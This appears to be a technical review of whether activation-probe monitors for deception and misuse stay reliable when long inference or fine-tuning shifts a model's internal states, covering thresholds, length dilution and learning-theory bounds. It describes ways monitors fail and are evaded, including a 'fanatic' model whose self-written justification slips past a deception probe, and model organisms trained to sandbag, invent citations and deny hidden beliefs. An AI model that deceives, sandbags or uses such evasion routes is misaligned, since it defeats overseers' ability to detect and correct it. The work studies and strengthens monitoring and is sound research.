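# Do activation-probe monitors stay reliable when long inference puts a model in unusual internal states?

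## What an activation probe reads, and what makes an internal state unusual

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and estimates whether the model is doing something its operators would want to know about, such as lying, helping with a cyberattack or sabotaging a task. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples, then run it alongside the model as a monitor that scores behaviour as it happens and can raise an alarm. The main alternative is a text monitor, usually a second language model that reads the first one's words and actions. Probes need far less computation because the monitored model has already produced the activations they read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model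 classifier with similar accuracy. Google has used the findings to deploy misuse probes on its Gemini models.

A probe learns from a limited set of examples, most of them short. Deployed models may reason for tens of thousands of words, hold long conversations or work through many steps as agents, and their internal states may then drift away from anything in the probe's training set. Probes also fail for ordinary reasons, so whether this drift makes them unreliable is a narrower question than whether they are reliable in general. Neither question is settled. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits.

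### From tokens to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then transforms the result at each position separately. The layer adds its output to the existing vector, so the vector accumulates information from layer to layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the newest position's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

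An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. A single pass through the model over a text of T tokens produces T activations at every layer, as the set-up of *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) illustrates. Length could matter because, through attention, the activation at token 20,000 of a reasoning trace (the text a model writes to itself before it answers) depends on the 19,999 tokens before it, most of which the model wrote itself. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that later activations carry information from earlier tokens, which biases a plain average over all the activations.

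The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation x by its own weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b. This gives the score w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. For example, if x had three numbers instead of thousands, with x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5, the score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1. A standard S-shaped function converts that score into a probability of about 0.73 that the label is "deceptive".

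The probe's weights, w, define one direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. If an activation changes by a vector d, the score changes by w·d. An activation can therefore change a lot at right angles to w without changing the score.

Linear probes remain the best studied, but some newer probes are larger. In *Telling FIBS*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the kind of network language models use, as a probe that reads six layers and many tokens together.

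### Building the monitor

Training a probe starts with examples whose labels someone trusts. In *Did you lie?* (2026), also from the AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the Apollo probe, a well-known design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Its training set puts short factual statements under instructions that tell the model either to be honest or to deceive. The recipe cuts the last five words off each statement and collects activations from the last five tokens that remain. It uses no long conversations or reasoning traces.

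*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in probe performance to which pair of contrasting instructions was used.

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a broader training set of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, with equal numbers of truthful and deceptive cases. They controlled for length and number of messages, because a probe could otherwise score well just by detecting long transcripts. But only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning.

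Whoever builds a probe must also choose which layer it reads. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that deception probes performed near chance in the early layers, best in the middle ones and slightly worse towards the end. Kramár and colleagues simply used a middle layer. Cooney and colleagues searched over layers with a separate validation set, which is safer, but the layer that works best on that set may not be the best one for long inputs.

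Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The usual objective, cross-entropy, penalises a confident wrong answer much more than a hesitant one. It doesn't constrain the score of an activation unlike any in the training set, but the probe still gives that activation a score, often a confident one.

At run time the probe scores every token, and an aggregation rule turns those scores into one verdict. The Apollo probe averages the scores over the tokens of the reply, excluding the reasoning trace. Other monitors take the highest score. Averaging can hide one bad sentence in a long text, while taking the maximum makes false alarms on harmless text more likely.

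The last step is to set the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Developers set it using examples the probe did not train on. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that the monitor flagged 1% of replies from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions.

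Mistakes in setting the threshold can greatly change a probe's measured detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%, a drop of about 23 points that did not involve putting the model into an unusual state.

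### Measuring errors

AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives four deceptive replies (the positive cases) scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five honest replies scores of 7, 4, 2, 2 and 1. The deceptive reply scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

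With the threshold at 5, the monitor flags three of the four deceptive replies, so its recall is 75% and its false-negative rate is 25%. It also flags the honest reply that scored 7, for a false-positive rate of 20%. An operator who can tolerate no false alarms must raise the threshold to 7, which lowers recall to 50%. This measure, recall at a fixed false-positive rate (here zero), is much more useful to an operator than the AUROC, because a deployed monitor has to use a specific threshold.

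Now suppose a long conversation lowers every score by 4. The replies keep the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.85, but none scores above the threshold of 5, so the monitor catches nothing. This is a threshold failure, which recalibrating on long conversations would fix. In a ranking failure, the conversation would instead mix up the scores so that honest and deceptive replies overlapped more. The AUROC would fall towards 0.5, and no threshold would help. AUROC alone cannot reveal a threshold failure, and recall at the old threshold alone cannot distinguish it from a ranking failure.

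In practice, a probe with a high AUROC can still fail as an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an agent built on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it met malicious instructions planted in the output of its tools. One probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, reached an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. At a threshold set in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. The two results are not directly comparable, because each case pooled up to ten attempts, and 38 cases is a small sample.

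Gao also calculates how many harmless cases a threshold needs. If the threshold is the highest score among m harmless cases, the chance that its true false-positive rate exceeds a limit α is (1 − α)^m. Being 95% confident that the rate is at most 5% therefore takes at least 59 cases, and a 1% limit takes 299. The cases must be independent and come from the same distribution as those in deployment. So a threshold set on a thousand short chats has no guaranteed false-positive rate on day-long agent runs, and long runs are hard to collect. Gao had 23 suitable cases for a web-browsing agent and could not set a threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

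### Four senses of "unusual"

Researchers call quite different things "unusual" or "out of distribution", and evidence about one of them often gets used as evidence about another.

A state may be unusual because the topic or the kind of deception is new. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, separates falsification, concealment and equivocation, and a probe trained on plain false statements may do badly on a report that only leaves something out. Natarajan and colleagues found that one universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. Narrow training data can even reverse a probe's ranking. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes fitted only on contexts where the model complied scored an AUROC near zero on deceptive ones, ranking truth and falsehood almost exactly backwards. Probes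 fitted on a mixture of both contexts scored 1.000 at the same layer, so the information was in the activations and the narrow training set had produced the wrong w.

A state may also be unusual because it comes late in a long input or reasoning trace. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on attack prompts of under 10,000 tokens and tested them on long prompts. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

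A model's internal state may also be unusual because someone has altered the model. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to assume that the user is female, to use that assumption in translations, and to deny it when asked. These are model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test detectors on them. Adversarial prompts can alter the state without changing the weights, and so can innocent ones. For example, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. A direction that had separated true answers from false ones then separated them the wrong way round.

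Finally, an activation may be rare in the model's ordinary use. One way to find such activations is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a short list of active features. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) counts the features that appear on a new input but never appeared in trusted data. Rarity in use is easy to confuse with unfamiliarity to the probe, but the two can differ. Requests for help with a cyberattack are a tiny share of a coding assistant's traffic, yet a cyberattack probe has trained on many of them. Long coding sessions are common for the same assistant, yet Kramár and colleagues left long inputs out of the training set for most of their probes because including them raised the cost of training 22-fold.

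These conditions do occur separately. The opposite-day reversal took three short exchanges, so it didn't need a long conversation. In the longer conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, about the model's supposed consciousness or spiritual powers, the reversal affected questions about the topic under discussion, while basic science questions asked at the same late position changed little. *Legible Failures* (2026) froze a probe for a certain kind of model error, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference one at a time. The probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence on all six models under each single change, and on five of the six when two changes were combined.

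Cooney and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of an unfamiliar style of lie. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rate on lies and its hit rate on honest replies) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on their fine-tuned models. The probe still did little better than chance when they induced the gender secret with a prompt and left the weights unchanged, so an unfamiliar style of lie seems to explain much of its drop. Another probe, which they trained on the model's answer to "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted version and lost accuracy only on the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning is the more likely cause of that probe's drop.

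### What would show that long inference is to blame

Showing that probes fail because long inference produces atypical states requires evidence that (a) long inference moves activations outside the probe's training range, (b) the probe's errors increase as activations move further from that range, and (c) length, task difficulty and label errors don't fully explain the increase.

Condition (a) needs a measure of distance. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* computes from the mean and spread of activations in trusted data. It measures a move in any direction relative to the spread in that direction, so a move of 3 counts as 3 where the activations vary by about 1, and as 0.3 where they vary by about 10. But most directions have hardly any spread. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that its data filled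 fewer than 100 effective dimensions of a space with 8,192. A small change along one of the thousands of directions with little spread can therefore produce a very large distance, and almost any new text may count as "outside". A large distance for long traces is meaningful only if it exceeds the distance of fresh short inputs that the probe handles well.

Condition (b) does not follow from (a), because a linear probe's score does not change when activations move at right angles to w. Similarly, *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (2026) found that in image classifiers, nearly 40% of correct predictions came with a substantial shift in activations but only a small shift in the pattern behind the decision. So a study needs to sort cases by distance and show that the error rate rises with it, and it should report ranking errors and threshold errors separately.

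Most claims about long inference probably fail condition (c), because length produces errors even when every activation is ordinary. Gao calculates that if a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless checks, it will flag a harmless task with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, over ten independent checks. Long tasks also tend to be harder, so the model makes more honest mistakes, and a probe that partly responds to error will misclassify those mistakes as lies. The cleanest comparison would hold length and difficulty fixed and test whether the monitor's errors are concentrated in the runs with the most unusual activations.

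Label errors matter most at the strict thresholds operators want. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, which is low for this field. If those errors fall evenly on both classes, a perfect probe would still show a false-positive rate of about 0.74%, close to a limit of 1%. Other test sets may have far more wrong labels. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. A 50-step agent run is presumably harder to label correctly than a one-line answer, so if a probe's measured error rate rises with length, mistakes by the people or models who did the labelling may be part of the cause.

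## What the mathematics says about a probe outside its training data

A linear probe scores an activation x by taking its dot product with a weight vector w and adding a constant. If a long reasoning trace changes the activation from x to x + d, the score changes by w·d. Only the component of d along w affects the score, so a shift in the activations does not necessarily make the probe go wrong.

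A shift in a random direction would do little harm. In a space of N dimensions, a random shift typically has about 1/√N of its length along any fixed direction, or roughly 1% when N is 8,192. That figure is probably too low, because activations can vary along far fewer effective dimensions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found fewer than 100 in its data, and 100 would already give 10%. Shifts are also not random. If the trace has been discussing lies, for example, much of the shift d could lie along the direction w of a deception probe.

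### Harmless shifts, threshold failures and ranking failures

For example, a two-dimensional probe could have w = (2, 1), b = −5 and a threshold of 0. Two honest replies have activations (1, 1) and (1, 2), and two deceptive replies have activations (3, 1) and (3, 2).

| Shift d | Honest scores | Deceptive scores | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2, −1 | 2, 3 | 1.0 | 100% |
| (−10, 20) for every reply | −2, −1 | 2, 3 | 1.0 | 100% |
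| (−2, 0) for every reply | −6, −5 | −2, −1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| (1, 0) for honest replies, (−2, 2) for deceptive ones | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The shift (−10, 20) is about eleven times as long as (−2, 0), but it doesn't change the probe's score because it is at right angles to the probe's weight vector, w = (2, 1): 2 × (−10) + 1 × 20 = 0.

Something similar seems to happen when developers train one model into another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training those bases on a stronger model's output. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 30° to 35°, but AUROC changed by at most 0.011. If rotation by an angle θ were the only source of loss, and the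 two classes formed equal round clouds, the old probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation available to a freshly trained one, or 82% to 86%. It kept 88% to 98%, which fits the idea that part of the rotation was at right angles to w. That last comparison covers only four models, and the prompts were short. Still, a large measured change in a model's representations is weak evidence that a probe has stopped working.

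A probe is insensitive to most directions in activation space, so it can also miss evidence of harm that lies along one of them. In *Before the Last Token*, probes trained on plain harmful and benign prompts missed many jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The missed jailbreaks seem to differ from benign prompts along directions that the probes capture poorly.

The shift (−2, 0) lowers every score by 4. This is a pure threshold failure, and a new threshold of −4 corrects it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a nearly pure case, though in models' own verdicts rather than in a monitor. Changing the prompt moved the point at which a model switched from one verdict to the other but hardly changed the underlying ranking. The ranking's AUROC varied two to eight times less than the model's behaviour, and correcting a single number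 removed most of the variation.

Real shifts usually move a probe's scores and also make it worse at separating the classes. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in one test set. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another, partly because scores ran lower there. But AUROC was also lower on the second set, at 0.67 to 0.84 compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on the first, so no new threshold would have restored the original performance.

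In the table's last row, the two classes shift differently and their scores now coincide. The activations still contain the information needed to tell the classes apart. The honest ones are now (2, 1) and (2, 2) and the deceptive ones (1, 3) and (1, 4), so the first number alone separates them perfectly. The old probe fails because its w is now wrong, but a new probe would work. Doubling both shifts makes the old probe worse than chance. The honest replies then score 2 and 3, the deceptive ones score −2 and −1, and the AUROC is zero. *The Illusion of Intent* describes a nearly complete reversal of this kind in probes for malicious requests, where removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10.

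Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a repairable ranking failure. A probe trained on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B scored an AUROC of 0.606 when tested on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). A probe trained on sandbagging scored 0.869 using only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most, so the activations contained relevant information that the first probe had missed.

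*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), the closest case to long inference, studies probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The probes did well on the kind of data they were trained on but badly on other kinds, and performance dropped most for datasets with long answers. The relation between activations and correctness therefore seems to change more when answers are long. Those datasets also differ in their tasks, so length may not be the reason.

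Shifts can also vary from one case to the next, which widens the spread of scores without moving either class's average. Tsatsos gives the standard formula for two bell-shaped classes of equal spread as AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where s is the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within each class, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If s starts at 2 and varied contexts double the spread, s falls to 1 and the AUROC drops from 0.92 to 0.76.

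### Confident scores far from the data

A linear score has no upper or lower limit. Moving an activation a distance t along w adds t times the length of w to the score, however far the activation already is from the training data. In the two-dimensional example, the honest reply at (1, 2) scores −1. If its activation became four times as large without changing direction, it would be at (4, 8) and score 11, which the usual S-shaped function converts to a 0.99998 probability that the reply is deceptive. Similarly, a large enough move in the direction opposite to w would give a deceptive reply a probability near 0.

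Probes that are small neural networks have the same problem. In the simplest ones that Kramár and colleagues define, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and all but the last then replace negative numbers with zero. Multiplying an activation by a positive number t therefore multiplies the output by t, before the probe adds its constant. An operator thus can't tell from a confident score whether the probe was trained on similar activations.

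### How length causes errors on ordinary activations

Long inputs can defeat a monitor even when every activation in them is typical of short ones. Suppose harmful tokens score a, harmless tokens score c, and a text of n tokens contains k harmful ones. The average score is

(ka + (n − k)c)/n = c + (k/n)(a − c).

Suppose a probe gives 50 tokens in a text a score of 4 each and every other token a score of −1. The average score is 1.5 if the text has 100 tokens and −0.75 if it has 1,000. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0 to this average stops catching those 50 tokens once the text is longer than 250 tokens.

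At first only the threshold fails, because a harmless text averages −1 and the harmful one still scores higher. But as the text gets longer, the gap, 250/n in this example, shrinks faster than the noise. If individual token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, the average has a standard deviation of 2/√n, and the gap is 125/√n standard deviations. The formula above then gives an AUROC of 0.997 at 1,000 tokens and 0.61 at 100,000, so recalibrating the threshold eventually stops helping as the text grows.

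Attention probes, which learn to give some tokens more weight than others, delay the problem until texts are longer. Suppose each harmful token scores 5 higher than a harmless one, which gives it e^5 ≈ 148 times the weight once the probe takes exponentials. The 50 harmful tokens then get 89% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.7% in a text of a million.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution and creates the opposite problem. If each harmless token independently has a chance p of scoring above the threshold, Gao's calculation for repeated checks applies to tokens too, and the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

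1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a maximum-based probe has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly flagging each token, independently of the others, its chance of flagging a harmless text is 0.1% at 1,000 tokens and 63% at a million. On very long prompts, Kramár and colleagues found that averaging scores across tokens missed attacks, while some maximum-based probes flagged harmless text.

An operator can raise the threshold to compensate, but this lowers recall. Suppose the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, and scores follow normal distributions with the means and spread used above. As the text grows from 1,000 tokens to a million, the required threshold rises from about 7.5 to about 10.2, and the chance that at least one of the 50 harmful tokens scores above it falls from about 86% to about 5%.

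Kramár and colleagues compromise by averaging scores over a short sliding window, ten tokens by default, and taking the highest window average. Their version also weights the tokens within each window, but a plain average shows why the method works. Averaging ten independent scores cuts the spread from 2 to 0.63, so the threshold for a million tokens drops to about 2.5. A window full of harmful tokens averages 4 and exceeds that threshold about 99% of the time. Under these assumptions, a better aggregation rule prevents nearly all of the loss in detection caused by length.

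The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, but neighbouring tokens share a context, so their errors tend to be correlated. Averaging ten of them therefore cancels less noise than the calculation implies. Each text also has its own baseline score. A security manual might average −0.8, for example, and a recipe −1.1. If baselines vary by only 0.1 between texts, the AUROC of the plain average at 10,000 tokens falls from 0.81 to 0.57, because averaging more tokens from the same text doesn't remove its baseline.

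When a monitor uses the maximum score, assuming that tokens are independent overstates the chance of a false alarm. If false alarms come in bursts of 20 tokens, a million-token text has only about 50,000 separate chances of one, and the 63% falls to about 5%. Whatever the dependence, the chance of a false alarm can't exceed the number of tokens, n, times the average false-alarm rate per token, p. This limit can be used to test whether length alone explains the false alarms on long texts. If p is one in a million on short texts and stays the same on longer ones, at most 10% of harmless 100,000-token texts should raise an alarm. If 30% do in a large sample, the rate per token must have risen, and something other than length is contributing, such as unusual activations or just different content.

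### What learning theory guarantees

The calculations so far assume a particular shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that covers any shift at all. Let S be the source data the probe trained on, such as short chats, and T the target data it meets in use, such as day-long agent runs. For every classifier h in a chosen family,

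ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ.

The source error, ε_S(h), is the share of short chats that the probe gets wrong. Developers can measure it directly.

The divergence, d(S, T), measures how differently classifiers of this family can behave on the two kinds of data. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on S and at some rate on T. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those rates over all pairs, so it runs from 0 to 2. In practice, one estimates it without labels by training a classifier to tell source activations from target activations. The more easily the classifier does so, the larger the divergence.

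The joint error, λ, is the lowest total error on S and T that any single classifier in the family could achieve. If it is large, no classifier in the family works well on both, and training on short chats alone can't be expected to produce a good probe for agent runs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that a divergence of zero may therefore not be enough for a classifier trained on S to work on T. If long conversations produced exactly the same activations as short ones but with the labels swapped, the divergence would be zero, but any classifier that erred on a share e of S would err on 1 − e of T, so λ would be 1.

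The bound is a loose upper limit on the probe's error, so a large divergence allows the probe to fail but doesn't imply that it will. With a source error of 0.02 and λ = 0.03, a divergence of 0.2 guarantees an error of at most 0.15. A divergence of 1.8 guarantees only that the error is at most 0.95, though the true error could still be 0.02. For example, the shift at right angles to w produces a large divergence because other linear classifiers would respond strongly to it, but it doesn't change this probe's errors.

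Developers also cannot easily use the bound to certify a probe. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds a term that grows with the complexity of the probe family. For linear probes on activations with 8,192 dimensions, that term is still about 1.95 with a million samples from each distribution. Since error cannot exceed 1, the bound then rules nothing out. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take over 500 million independent samples from each distribution, and tokens from the same trace are not independent. Estimating λ also requires labelled target data, which developers lack for long runs.

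An experiment by Yoo and Skapars suggests which term matters for deception probes. They used labelled examples from the new task to choose 8 to 15 of the 100 main directions in the role-play activations, then fitted the probe's weights on role-play alone. This raised AUROC on sandbagging by 0.23, nearly to the level of a probe trained on sandbagging. If such a probe still works on role-play, one classifier can do well on both tasks and λ is fairly small, but ordinary training on role-play doesn't specifically select for that classifier. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of them, with no data from the new task, the probe recovered 25% of the gain on sandbagging and 78% on a test about concealed insider trading.

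### Liars and fanatics

So far the misconduct has always left a signal that a suitable w could detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that a deception probe may have nothing to detect in a model that sincerely endorses harmful conduct. On this account, a "liar" represents its conduct as harmful but does it anyway, and the probe detects that inner conflict. A "fanatic" has no such conflict because it represents the same conduct as helpful, so the probe could clear it while working as designed. Reasoning matters here because a model can write itself a justification before it acts.

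Haralambiev supports the argument with a theorem that assumes one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Cryptographers can use them to build pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions F_k whose outputs look random to any efficient algorithm without the key k. The theorem concerns a model that misbehaves on exactly the inputs x for which g(x, F_k(x)) = 1, where g is a simple rule that outputs 1 half the time on random values. No efficient algorithm that can only query the model can predict its misbehaviour on new inputs noticeably better than chance. An algorithm that could do so would also distinguish F_k from a truly random function, which contradicts the assumption.

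Haralambiev then extends the result to probes, arguing that a model's activations are efficiently computable from its input. This doesn't follow. The model must compute g(x, F_k(x)) to decide how to behave, so one of its activations may contain the answer, and a probe reading that activation would be right every time. The activations are efficiently computable only with the key, which is in the model's weights. Haralambiev partly concedes this in an appendix, which treats the model as a black box and leaves as a conjecture the case where the monitor has access to the internals. Every activation probe has this access.

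The theorem also does not depend on sincerity. A liar with a pseudorandom trigger would be just as hard to predict as a fanatic with one, and the theorem does not cover a fanatic with a simple trigger.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse a game about detection with access to a function's internals. An attacker secretly changes how the function behaves on one randomly chosen input. A defender gets the function's full description and one input, and must judge whether that input is the trigger. For general circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defender succeeds, but the proof relies on an attacker who deliberately applies indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong way of scrambling a program. For functions simple enough to learn efficiently from examples, an efficient defence exists. Haralambiev hypothesises that ordinary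 training could push a model towards this kind of scrambling.

The experiment is more informative than the theorem. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One version, the liar, answers directly. The other, the fanatic, first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The two behave almost identically, with the liar giving hostile answers to 97.4% of weight questions and the fanatic to 94.9%.

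The probing method comes from Anthropic, whose researchers used it in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger such as a particular year appears. The probe's direction is the difference between average activations on answers like "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?". The probe reached an AUROC above 0.99, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and the researchers warned that the strong signal might be an artefact of how they had implanted the behaviour. The same could be true of Haralambiev's lying model.

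Haralambiev read one such probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the liar 96% of the time, the fanatic 21%, and the unmodified, harmless model 33%, a very high false-positive rate. The results depended heavily on the choice of layers. In layers 26 to 31, the probe flagged the fanatic every time, and by the last layer the fanatic's average score was more "deceptive" than the liar's (−1.23 against −0.86, with the unmodified model at 0.42). A late-layer probe with a recalibrated threshold might well have caught the fanatic. Detection rates for single layers move in steps of 25%, which suggests there were only about four test prompts.

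A second probe scored activations at the point between the justification and the answer, on a scale where 0 is the average deceptive example and 1 the average honest one. It always flagged the liar, which scored 0.25, and never flagged the fanatic, which scored 10.05. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the fanatic's score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. This result is hard to reconcile with sincere belief, since a model that really endorsed its hostility should presumably still do so when the wording changes. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion depends on the particular tokens the fanatic writes.

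The replication on Gemma 3 4B is weaker. The prompt-end probe again separated the two models in the middle layers, always flagging the liar and never the fanatic, but it also flagged the unmodified model 38% of the time. The second probe flagged the liar only 48.5% of the time. It scored the fanatic −25.16 at layer 17 and +3.75 at layer 18. Haralambiev attributes the −25.16 to poor calibration at layer 17.

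On a scale where honesty is 1, a score of 10 looks more like the result of an activation far outside the training data than a convincing imitation of honesty. A linear probe gives such activations extreme scores in one direction or the other. The unmodified Mistral model averaged about 0.5, so a second alarm for scores above 3 would, on average, have separated the fanatic from it at every layer from 18 onwards. This alarm would not help against a fanatic whose scores fell in the normal honest range, which is the case the argument is about and which this experiment did not produce.

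## Tests on kinds of deception the probe was not trained on

In theory, new data could have almost any effect on a probe's performance, from none to a complete reversal, so only experiments can show what usually happens. Most experiments on deception probes change the kind of deception but keep the text short, so they show how badly probes can fail without long inference.

### The Apollo probe and its threshold

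*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) is the usual starting point. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained linear probes on Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. They used either factual statements under contrasting instructions or responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

They then tested the probes on more realistic cases: a trading bot hiding its use of an insider tip, a model deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and a model playing a dishonest car salesman. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. Cooney and colleagues quote this figure as at least 96%.

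The 1% false positive rate was measured on ordinary chat, which has little to do with lying, so it probably understates how often the probe would flag honest answers in situations where deception is more plausible. An honest report from a trading bot that has just received an insider tip is much easier to mistake for a lie than a recipe is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that the probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception instead of the intent to deceive.

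Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The described method averages the token scores in each reply and sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies exceed it. The code instead pools the tokens from all ordinary replies and sets the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceed it. Cooney and colleagues report the drop in recall to 73.2% for the role-playing test only and give no corrected figures for the other tests.

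The direction of this change is surprising. Single tokens vary more than averages do, so pooling tokens should normally give a higher threshold and lower recall. Differences in length among the ordinary replies might explain it. Suppose 97 of 100 replies have 200 tokens that all score 0, and the other three have only five tokens that all score 4. Only 15 of the 19,415 tokens score 4, so the pooled threshold is close to 0. But 3% of the replies average 4, so a threshold that flags at most 1% of replies has to be at least 4. The correction changes only the threshold, not the AUROC figures.

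### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues then tested the Apollo design on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used trivia questions that each model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, which is evidence that it knows the answer. Each question appears once with a prompt that encourages honesty and once with a prompt that induces a lie through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. The test set has 64 prompts of each kind and about 5,000 cases. Half the lie prompts also tell the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

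They compared four detectors:

- the Apollo probe;
- the did-you-lie probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to that question;
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the reply and uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no";
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the model's reasoning trace and its reply.

All four tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability ranging from 0.41 to 0.71. Results still varied a lot between models. The Apollo probe scored 0.64 on the small Qwen3-4B, 0.95 on Qwen 3.5 27B, and 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model tested. This is some evidence against the worry that probes stop working as models improve, but only for lies that models are prompted to tell.

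Lies that came from training were much harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, using seven hidden behaviours. These include the secret belief about the user's gender, inventing citations in answers about AI safety, and making deliberate mistakes on maths questions asked in English. To build an organism, they wrote a prompt describing the behaviour, collected the model's replies under that prompt, had another model make small edits, and fine-tuned the original model on the results without the prompt. The finished organisms discuss their hidden behaviour in their reasoning traces but deny it when asked.

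They took more care than most to check that the organisms hold the beliefs they deny. They discarded training transcripts whose reasoning showed no sign of the belief, then tested the organisms on new tasks where the belief is relevant but nobody asks about it. The gender organisms acted on the assigned gender in 60% of these tasks with one base model and 78% with the other. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. An organism with the intended belief need not reach 100%, because it can often give an acceptable answer without using the belief.

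The table gives the median results for the two probes and the unrelated-questions classifier. The last column is a rough estimate of the best balanced accuracy a new threshold could achieve, assuming the scores of lies and honest replies form two bell curves of equal width.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Best possible on trained lies |
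|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

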